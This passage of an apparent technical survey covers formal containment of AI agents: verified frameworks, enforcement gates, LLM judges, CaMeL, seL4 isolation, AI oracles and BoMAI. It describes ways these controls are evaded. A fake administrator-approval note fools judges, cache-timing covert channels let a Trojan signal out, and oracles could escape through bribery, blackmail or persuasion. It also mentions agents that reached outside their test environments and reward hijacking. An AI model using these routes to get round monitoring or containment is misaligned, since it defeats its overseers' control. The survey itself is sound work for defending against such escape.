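Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in a seven-phase process that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny checks the proofs, but a model that sees the code might write a specification that only redescribes it, which the code would trivially satisfy. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney gave the model a description of the interface and a template, but not the code, when it wrote the safety property. They call this an information barrier.

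Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final verification. First, the files had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. The other two checks deliberately broke the proof and required Dafny to reject the result. One weakened the proof's main invariant to almost nothing, and the other introduced a plausible modelling mistake.

One workflow reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. The four runs compared the process with and without the barrier. Every path through the workflows passed all three checks, and Dafny verified each one in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so writing the proofs took far more computation than checking them.

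One of these successful proofs had a safety clause that restricted nothing. In the document workflow, the agent may read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the language model recorded each document as if it were a tool call, so the clause "every tool call is on the approved list" did cover documents. Without the barrier, the model left the field unused because the workflow had no tool calls of the expected kind. The list of tool calls was then empty in every reachable state, so the clause was true no matter which documents the agent read.

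All three checks passed because they tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety clause applies to something in at least one reachable state. This would catch empty clauses, but a clause can apply to real events and be too weak. For example, the published clause on file paths requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If paths are plain text, "/work/../private" satisfies the clause but leads outside the "/work" folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A careful programmer would resolve such paths before checking them, but the clause would hold whether or not this was done.

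### What the theorem still assumes

According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed container can fail because the refinement proof fails, because the policy omits something, or because some effect bypasses the interface. Dafny detects only the first. The trusted base also includes Dafny, its compiler, which turns the verified program into Python, and the code that passes the AI's actions to the container. The proof does not model timing, concurrency or hardware, so it would not cover the fault that let the payment wrapper approve two simultaneous requests.

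Effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect goes through the verified interface, is the hardest of these to establish. It has to hold for the Python runtime, the operating system, the network and every program the agent can reach. Engineers usually enforce it with a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a process can access. Moon and Varshney point out that production sandboxes are audited but not formally verified. In April 2026, security researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a nearly decade-old flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain full control of the machine.

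OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems from test environments believed to be closed. These incidents are relevant to effect exclusivity.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on training, does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers all sequences of actions, but less clearly true of a deployed system. Effect exclusivity either holds or fails for a given machine, but if it fails, a more capable AI is more likely to find the gap. They reply that such gaps can be audited and repaired regardless of the AI's capability. But repair comes too late if the first escape does irreversible harm.

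### Narrow interfaces and command shells

What the theorem guarantees depends on what each permitted action can do. If the approved list contains only a calculator and a calendar, the clause "every tool call is on the approved list" rules out deleting files and sending email, because neither tool can do these things.

If the agent is also given a command shell, which runs any command it types, the proof of the clause is still valid, but a single permitted call can delete files, send email or install a new program. The theorem then guarantees little more than that the agent used the shell. A policy could inspect the text of each command, but by Rice's theorem no filter can correctly sort all commands by what they will do. A filter that accepts only a short list of recognisable commands can be sound, and it turns the shell back into a narrow interface.

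If an agent has to write and run code, its operator can put the shell inside a sandbox with no network connection and no valuable files. The boundary that matters is then the edge of the sandbox, and a safety proof has to cover the operating system that enforces it.

The designer of a container has to decide in advance what the agent may do. Moon and Varshney regard this as an advantage because anyone can read and dispute a list of permitted actions, whereas the effects of training are opaque. They exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method's scope because the container does not interpret what a message means.

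### Which policies a gate can enforce

A container must decide on each action before it sees the next one, which limits the policies it can enforce. In the July preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that allow, block or replace an irreversible action just before it happens. A gate is sound if what it lets through never violates the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never changes a sequence of proposals that complies with the policy. A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

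Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense and the gate can compute whether the actions so far comply. In that case, the gate blocks any action that would complete a violation. The payment wrapper does this for the policy "the total never exceeds 100".

The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows why other policies fail. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it, because a confirmation may follow. If the agent never confirms, the money has already gone and the gate has allowed a violation. A monitor could enforce this policy if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide immediately. Deciding at random or replacing the payment with another action does not help.

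It can also be impossible to determine whether a policy ever forbids anything. Ray shows that no algorithm can decide this for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. An algorithm does exist for a more restricted language, though it may take a long time to run. That language can still express spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". An empty clause got through PocketFlow's checks, so being able to test for this is a good reason to write policies in a simple language.

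### When the gate relies on a judge

The results so far assume that the gate can determine whether an action complies. This is easy for a spending cap but much harder for a rule against emailing personal information to strangers, because checking that rule requires interpreting the text. In practice, another language model, called a judge, often does the interpreting, and it can make mistakes.

Ray gives a statistical certificate for this case. The operator collects examples of violations and sets the judge's threshold so that the expected probability of missing one is at most δ/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The probabilities for the H steps add up to at most δ, so the probability that a violation gets through during the episode is also at most δ. For a limit of 5% over 20 steps, the judge may miss at most 0.25% of violations.

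The certificate assumes that violations in actual use are statistically interchangeable with the collected examples. The havoc model avoids this kind of assumption about the AI and anyone trying to manipulate it. The assumption can easily fail. When Ray gave the judges text with an added 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

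A judge can also satisfy the certificate by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. With a 5% limit on missed violations, calibration made every judge block every instruction. With a 10% limit, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray proves that tests run without the gate may therefore fail to show how much must be given up for safety. In a simplified version of the argument, two agents each take two steps. The first step is a violation half the time, and the judge's score does not indicate when. If nothing is blocked, the second step is always harmless, so the two agents behave identically. If the gate blocks the first step, agent A still does something harmless next, but agent B attempts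 a new violation half the time.

To let no violations through, the gate must block the first step of both agents. It can then allow A's second step but must block B's. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per episode for A and 1 for B. Without a gate, both agents produce the same records and receive the same scores from the judge, so no analysis of that data could reveal the difference. The certificate may also stop applying, because an agent that tries another route after a refusal may produce violations unlike the examples.

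Ray shows how to calculate the best possible trade-off if the operator has a complete finite model of how the agent and its surroundings respond to being blocked. But this is a strong assumption about the AI, because the model has to describe how it responds.

To measure the effect of blocking, Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes without a gate and with each of two gates. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of episodes without a gate and in 0.4% with a gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge. That gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22. The safety of a gated agent therefore has to be tested with the gate on.

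### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, which is a less fallible signal than a judge's opinion of a text.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, which uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without reading any outside data. The quarantined model reads the outside data but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels every value with its source and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call.

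Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a discussion channel and send him a meeting time. The plan has three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the message. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the privileged model never reads the posts. The attacker may still get the quarantined model to return a false address. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the message from going there, but it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same channel.

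CaMeL and containment verification make different assumptions about the AI. CaMeL's protection against added steps depends on the privileged model writing a plan that serves the user. If that model wrote a harmful plan by itself, only the policies on tool calls could block it. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, the system's own instructions and the output of some tools.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo with little change in the number of tasks completed. This result is experimental, and the original system was not formally verified. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), strong guarantees about information flow would be hard to add because plans are written in a subset of Python and inherit features that make programs difficult to analyse in advance.

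CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, fills part of this gap by translating each plan into a finite-state machine and checking it before any tool runs. It can check requirements such as "every incident ticket that is opened is eventually closed". Ray's theorem shows that no gate can enforce this kind of requirement one action at a time, but CaMeLoT checks the whole plan in advance. As a deliberate precaution, it treats loops as possibly ending after any number of repetitions, so it may reject some safe plans. It also requires the agent to commit to a plan before acting.

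Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee for one agent does not carry over when several such agents give each other tasks, and designed an extension to cover this case.

### The kernel underneath

A framework runs on an operating system, so effect exclusivity depends on that system keeping the AI away from everything else. The proofs about the seL4 microkernel are the best available evidence that an operating system's core can do this. In these proofs, the programs that run on the kernel are untrusted. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorisation (integrity), interfering with other programs' access to resources (availability), or learning information without authorisation (confidentiality).

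A program on seL4 can run any ordinary instruction, so its interface is much wider than PocketFlow's. The theorem is still strong because it concerns only isolation between programs. It does not restrict how a program uses the access it has, so if an operator gives an agent a network connection, the kernel will let the agent use it for anything.

An operator could combine the two kinds of proof by running the AI in one seL4 process whose only channel leads to a verified framework in another. The kernel proof would support effect exclusivity, and the framework proof would cover what passes through the channel. For a framework like PocketFlow, though, the trusted base would still include the Python runtime.

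The kernel proof also has conditions. Integrity holds only if whoever sets up the system does not give the isolated programs write access to each other. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the verification covers only a single processor core. It also excludes timing channels, through which one program can signal to another by how long its operations take. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* adds that none of the verified versions accounts for the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.

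These exclusions matter for AI because large models usually run on many cores and on accelerators that access memory directly. An operator could run the model on a separate machine and use seL4 only for the software that carries out the model's actions, but the model's machine would then need to be contained too.

Size is another obstacle. Heiser reports that the original correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Automated proof-writing like that used for PocketFlow may reduce the effort, although PocketFlow is a tiny program with a simple policy.

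The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, defects turned up in every category of code and hardware behaviour that the proofs assume to be correct.

Faults continued to turn up in 2026 in parts of seL4 that its proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published in July, describes a critical fault that let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel, even in some verified configurations. The fault was in how the kernel handles cache maintenance, which the proof assumes to be correct. A later release, described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the developers thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

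According to the same page, the confidentiality proof is now complete for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof covers information leaking between programs without permission, but not harm an AI does through a channel its operator deliberately left open, such as its answers.

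## Can a container be sealed and still give useful answers?

An operator could prevent an AI from doing harm through permitted channels, such as its answers, by permitting none. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) precisely defined such a seal for computer security, calling it noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

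### A perfect seal

Let q stand for everything the operator types and a for everything the AI does, and let out(q, a) be what the operator sees as a result. The AI is noninterfering if

out(q, a) = out(q, a′) for every q and any two courses of action a and a′.

Under the definition, the operator of a completely sealed AI sees the same thing whatever the AI does, even if it does nothing. If the operator asks whether a bridge design is sound, the display cannot depend on whether the AI found a flaw, so the AI cannot tell the operator anything. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a completely leakproof AI would be pointless, because an AI is useful to us only if it affects us somehow.

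Practical systems weaken the requirement. A policy lists who may send information to whom, and the proof must show that information flows in no other way. The seL4 kernel's confidentiality proof works this way.

Even the weaker requirement is harder to prove than a spending cap. A single run of the payment wrapper can show that the total has passed 100, but showing a leak requires comparing two runs that start out differing only in the secret. Pérez-Acle's rule about the two memos has this form, and no procedure can confirm every violation of it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that we cannot capture such a requirement just by outlawing certain behaviours.

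This causes trouble for refinement, the method Moon and Varshney used to carry a safety proof from a simple model to a detailed one. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number generator whose specification lets it return any integer. A program that returns the value of a secret integer variable refines this specification but leaks the secret. The seL4 team avoided this by writing a specification that determines everything an observer can see.

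### Channels that nobody intended

A covert channel carries information through a mechanism not meant for communication, like the file locks in Lampson's example. Some covert channels are also side channels, which an attacker can exploit even if the program holding the secret was not designed to leak it. For example, an encryption program may take longer with some keys than with others. Other covert channels need a Trojan, an insider that deliberately signals to a spy outside. Anyone who wants to contain an AI without assuming anything about it has to plan for a Trojan.

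A Trojan can signal through the cache, a small, fast memory in which a processor keeps recently used data:

1. The spy reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. The Trojan runs. To send a 1, it reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its data again and times the operation. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

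Two programs can pass information through timing without touching each other's memory, so they break no rule about memory access. The seL4 proofs do not cover these timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges, the approach behind the proofs does not model time.

The noninterference theorem is still true, but the model's out(q, a) does not include how long anything took. Adding time would leave out the processor's temperature, power use, radio emissions and sound, all of which researchers have used to extract information. Buckley and colleagues exclude these physical channels because the receiver generally has to be near the machine.

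### Proofs about timing

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that an operating system should keep programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it keeps them out of each other's memory. The kernel gives each program its own region of the larger caches outside the processor core. It cannot divide the small caches inside the core, so it resets them whenever it switches programs. A reset takes longer when there is more to clear, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time to start the next program.

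A proof that this works would ideally start from the exact memory accesses a processor makes and their order, but manufacturers leave these unspecified so that they can keep improving their designs. Buckley and colleagues instead prove their result for every sequence of accesses to the addresses a program might touch. This resembles the havoc model, except that here the processor is the unknown.

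Their theorem applies only to a kernel model that already prevents leaks between programs, accesses only addresses in the running program's region, and switches programs correctly. It also assumes a single core and hardware that resets and divides its caches as required. Under these conditions, no secret reaches any part of the modelled hardware that the next program can observe, including the clock.

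Nobody has yet shown that seL4 meets these conditions. Sison reported in a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, that the proof for seL4's abstract model was still in progress. The proof for the C code comes after that. The team's first attempt broke the kernel's existing proofs in more than 685 places, so they changed their approach.

Even when finished, these proofs will cover only programs that are totally isolated from each other, and a container that answers questions is not. When messages go only one way, with one program writing to shared memory and another only reading it, the reading still changes what is in the cache, and the writer can detect the change by timing its own accesses. Copying each message between separate buffers closed this backward channel in tests on seL4, but proving it closed is a later step in Sison's plan.

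The effort also depends on the processor. Sison (2026) writes in the July abstract of *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested could not reset some of their internal state, so certain channels were impossible to close. An experimental processor based on the open RISC-V architecture has an instruction that can do this.

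Buckley and colleagues used that processor to measure a channel through the kernel's own code. When two programs shared one copy of the kernel, each attempt carried 0.0096 bits, so a Trojan would need about a hundred attempts to send one bit. With separate copies, the figure fell to 0.0001, which is indistinguishable from noise. *fence.t.s* (2024) reports that a similar instruction closed the tested channels on a faster processor. But these measurements cover only the channels that researchers thought to test. *Granite* (2026) aims to supply the missing hardware proof, which would show that a processor design leaks no more timing information than its contract allows.

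### Oracles and short answers

If engineers close every covert channel, the AI can affect the world only by answering questions. Such an AI is called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) cites that paper for the ways an oracle might escape through its answers, including feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and subtly changing the world until somebody releases it.

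Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle will then give such an answer. They propose two designs meant to be safe even then.

The low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a list of answers that people have approved in advance, such as "yes" and "no". If no answer on the list would get the oracle released, it doesn't matter which one it picks. For a single answer, this argument, like the payment theorem, assumes nothing about the AI's goals or intelligence.

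The difficulty is approving the list, because b bits of output allow 2^b possible answers. Ten bits allow 1,024 answers, which a person spending five minutes on each could check in about 85 hours. A thousand bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text, allow about 10^301 answers, and no person or computer can check that many one by one.

Answers can also be dangerous in combination. Two 10-bit answers in a row make 1,048,576 possible pairs, which would take the same person about 42 working years to go through. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an operator who trusts any 5-bit message but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the operator gets half of the answer from each of two oracles. Each half is harmless, but together they could form a message that gets both oracles released.

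To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the operator to verify and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also assume that the oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. The argument for a single answer did not require this assumption about the AI.

The operator also has to count the bits in covert channels. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" can send ten more bits if it can choose which of the next 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes) to answer in. Showing every answer at a fixed time removes those bits.

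Sometimes a program can check a long output so that nobody has to read it. An AI could write a million-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture and pass it to a proof checker that displays only "valid" or "invalid". The operator receives one bit, and if the checker is sound, "valid" means that the conjecture is true. This works for mathematics because the rules fully specify what counts as a correct proof. Advice about a company or a patient has no such complete specification, so a program cannot check it in this way.

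An answer that is safe to read may not be safe to act on. If a chemist plans to make whichever compound the oracle picks from a list of 1,024, all 1,024 have to be safe to make, because the oracle could pick the most dangerous one.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that restricting what an AI can do is at best a temporary measure. That claim is too strong for a single 10-bit answer, because the argument there holds as long as the list is safe. It is more plausible for oracles in regular use, since their operators will want more and longer answers than anyone can check.

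### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle can also make its own predictions come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may word its answer in a way that makes it come true. But people who ask about future dangers want a warning that helps them prevent those dangers, which would make the prediction false.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive. After the oracle answers, a random event with a small probability p decides what happens next:

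- If the event occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
- If it does not occur, the oracle gets zero reward and is shut down. Only then do people read the answer.

Let F be the quantity the oracle has to predict and o its answer, and let the reward for accuracy be −(F − o)². Let m and v be the mean and variance of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. The oracle's expected reward is then

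−p × (v + (m − o)²).

The oracle cannot change p. It also cannot change m or v, because they describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is m. A message that persuades its reader to open the box does not increase the oracle's reward, because people read answers only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

This argument needs more assumptions than the one for the low-bandwidth oracle. The oracle must pursue this reward and care about nothing that happens after the episode ends, so the result belongs to the objective-based approach even though the oracle is in a box. The automatic system, which receives the answer even when people do not see it, must be impossible to manipulate. In those cases, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first may predict a world in which they have read the second one's reply.

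The design also limits what people can ask. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden, because otherwise there is no outcome on which to base the reward.

The answers also describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company earned 7.8 once people read the prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers would have predicted 10.5, which would have been correct partly because the prediction itself raised the profit (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

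### What an answer does to its reader

In containment verification, a policy can cover the display of a message. The formal model does not include what the reader believes afterwards or does because of the message, so the proof does not cover these effects even if the container is perfect.

The message "The pump is safe up to 12 bar" is helpful if the limit really is 12 bar, may kill somebody if the limit is 8, and is harmless to a reader who has no pump. The system's action is the same in all three cases. A specification written only over actions cannot separate them, because they differ in the pump's actual limit and in who reads the message. To account for these differences, someone would need a world-model that predicts what each reader will do after each message.

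This gap would matter less if people were hard to influence by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026, since revised) reports four preregistered experiments on this, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

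The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. They chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
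|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

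The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words per message and slowed its replies to 92 seconds, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. Roughly 350 words per conversation also left far more possible messages than anyone could check. The experiment therefore supports limiting an oracle's output, but it doesn't establish a safe amount of free text.

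A filter for manipulative language would probably miss much of this influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, identifies factual richness as a main source of AI persuasiveness and finds conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to the reader helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

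The effects faded over months. Among participants in the opinion experiments who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring for the operator of a contained AI, because persuasion would only have to last the moment it takes to release the system.

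None of these participants was a trained operator guarding a dangerous system, and changing one's mind about a policy is a much smaller step than releasing an AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays the AI and tries, often successfully, to persuade another to let it out, but these games are weak evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues do establish that ordinary text from existing systems changes what people think and do, and a proof about actions does not cover those effects.

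A proof can cover some of the effects of an AI's answers if the operator decides beforehand how to act on each one. If the operator always responds to answer 17 by running test 17, for example, giving that answer amounts to running the test, and a specification can cover it. This requires a short list of answers and an operator who never departs from the planned responses. Another proposal is to seal the operator in with the AI, since the AI may persuade the operator.

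## Can containment and a limited objective be proved safe together?

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019, published by the AI conference AAAI in 2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed sealing the operator in a container with the AI. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), gives the AI an objective that ends when the container opens.

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward, which people set to reflect how well it does its task. But a sufficiently capable learner might get more reward by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward, then removing anyone who could interfere. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking, and they regard it as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, not a malfunction. They wanted to design a learner that would gain nothing from reward hijacking.

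### The room and the door

The computer and its operator share a room with one door, and no information leaves while the door is closed. An episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. A new episode starts only when an operator is inside and the door has locked again. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

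BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, all the rewards it is trying to maximise are fixed, so taking over the world could not increase them.

The room would not be enough if the AI cared about rewards beyond the current episode. Suppose an AI in the same room cares about its total reward over the next thousand episodes, each with ten steps. It could persuade the operator to go home and write a program that sets all its future rewards to 1. Even if it lost half of the current episode's reward by doing so, it would gain more than it lost within a few episodes.

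The short horizon would not be enough without the room either. A myopic AI with an internet connection might take control of the reward channel at step 2 and collect the maximum reward for the remaining eight steps. A short horizon only limits the time available for a plan to produce reward, and a fast AI may not need much.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it has no incentive to affect the outside world. This is weaker than being harmless, because BoMAI also has no incentive to avoid outside damage. If two messages would earn the same reward, it chooses between them arbitrarily.

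### The agent's own world-model

The argument so far concerns what actually causes BoMAI's reward. BoMAI acts on a learned world-model, which may be wrong about those causes.

In one possible world-model, the reward is the number that the operator types. In another, it is the number that the computer's memory holds a year later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the past equally well. But an agent using the second model has a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving, the operator starts a process that overwrites the memory with a 1. A myopic agent in a perfect box could therefore still plan to interfere with the outside world.

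Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not guarantee that the agent it describes will behave nicely. The data cannot rule out the second model, so they try to make it improbable from the start.

### A penalty on memory

BoMAI gives every possible world-model a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans using only that model.

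Each model is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, the program reads BoMAI's actions and outputs the operator's replies and rewards, using only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output anything. A model's prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1.

The true world-model can save memory during an episode. With the door closed, nothing BoMAI causes outside can affect the current rewards, so the model can leave the outside world frozen and update it after the episode ends. But the memory-cell model has to output a reward during the episode that depends on what the operator will do after leaving, so it has to compute those later events within the same limited memory.

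If that takes ten extra cells, the model's prior probability falls by a factor of about a thousand when β is 1/2, and by a factor of 10^20 when β is 1/100. Data won't close this gap as long as both models predict equally well. The prior also depends on which program computes the model, and the memory-cell model might have an advantage there, so β has to be small enough to outweigh that advantage.

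### Learning from a mentor

An AI could be unambitious simply by doing nothing, so Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually becomes capable. Their proof uses the Prior Support Assumption, which states that BoMAI's world-models include the true environment and that the behaviours it considers possible for a human mentor include the mentor's true behaviour. One way to satisfy this is to include every computable possibility. The prior must also have finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

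The mentor is needed because a learner has to try unfamiliar actions. Cohen posted a draft of the paper on the Alignment Forum as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and in the discussion he explained why BoMAI does not explore by itself. A curious enough agent would eventually try killing everyone, just to check whether that raised its reward. Instead, the mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses all the actions in some episodes. The probability that episode i is one of these is

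p(i) = min(1, η × G(i)),

where G(i) measures how much BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor in that episode and η is a positive constant.

The Limited Exploration theorem states that the expected value of p(1)² + p(2)² + p(3)² + … is finite. In outline, BoMAI expects to learn at least p(i) × G(i) from episode i, which is at least p(i)²/η. Its total learning cannot exceed its initial uncertainty, so the sum is finite. For example, p(i) = 1/i would satisfy the theorem, and the mentor would then control about 14 of the first million episodes on average. The actual numbers could be much larger, because the bound in the proof is divided by the prior probabilities of the true environment and the mentor's true behaviour, which may be tiny.

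The Human-Level Intelligence theorem states that, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually stays above the mentor's or within any chosen margin below it. The proof has three steps:

1. As data accumulate, the most probable model's predictions become accurate, both for BoMAI's own way of acting and for the mentor's.
2. BoMAI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to this model. By the model's estimate, it therefore does at least as well as the mentor would.
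3. The model's estimates approach the true values, so this also becomes true of the real rewards, up to a margin that shrinks to zero.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be vastly superhuman, but they do not prove it. The theorem also measures ability only by the operator's rewards. If the operator asks for a research proposal, BoMAI has an incentive to write a convincing one, and the proposal's correctness affects the reward only if the operator can judge it before leaving the room.

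### The safety proof

The safety proof uses two definitions. A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the current episode. The model in which the operator types the reward is benign, but the memory-cell model is not. A world-model is ε-accurate from a given episode onwards if the model's probability for any future event or sequence of events is within ε of the true probability, given how BoMAI actually acts.

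The Space Requirements Assumption states that, for small enough ε, with probability 1, every model that is ε-accurate but not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. Intuitively, an accurate model already has to represent the room, and also representing outside events takes extra memory.

Lemma 1 states that as the memory-penalty parameter β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's most probable model uses no more memory than the true model from some episode onwards. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that use more memory than the true model into one weighted average. By a known result in probability theory, the probability is at most 1/c that this average infinitely often assigns data from the true environment at least c times the probability that the true model assigns them. So if the true model's prior is more than c times the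 combined prior of the memory-heavy models, the probability that a memory-heavy model is the most probable one infinitely often is below 1/c. A small enough β achieves this for any c, because each memory-heavy model's prior contains at least one more factor of β than the true model's.

The main result, the Eventual Benignity theorem, states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode after some point. The proof combines the lemma with the assumption:

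1. With probability 1, the most probable model is ε-accurate from some episode onwards. This follows from an earlier theorem of Hutter's and the Prior Support Assumption.
2. By the Space Requirements Assumption, any ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model.
3. By Lemma 1, with a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, the most probable model uses no more memory than the true model from some episode onwards.
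4. Take any episode after both of these points, and suppose that the most probable model is not benign. It is ε-accurate by step 1, so it uses more memory than the true model by step 2, which contradicts step 3. The model is therefore benign.

This argument is valid, but an engineer cannot use it to choose β. Suppose the prior is β^ℓ times a weight for each program, and the weights add up to 1. The prior odds of the true model against all the memory-heavy models together are then the weight of the true model's program times (1 − β)/β. If that weight is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of about 10^−8 or less. The weight of a program that describes the real world is unknown and probably far smaller than one in a million.

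A small β also slows learning. With β at 10^−8, a model that needs a thousand more cells than a cruder one must assign the observed data a probability 10^8000 times higher before BoMAI will use it, other things being equal.

The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues remark that all results in computer science assume this, but here a badly mistaken agent would attempt such tampering. If it succeeded before the theorem took effect, the theorem would no longer apply.

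### Evidence for the space assumption

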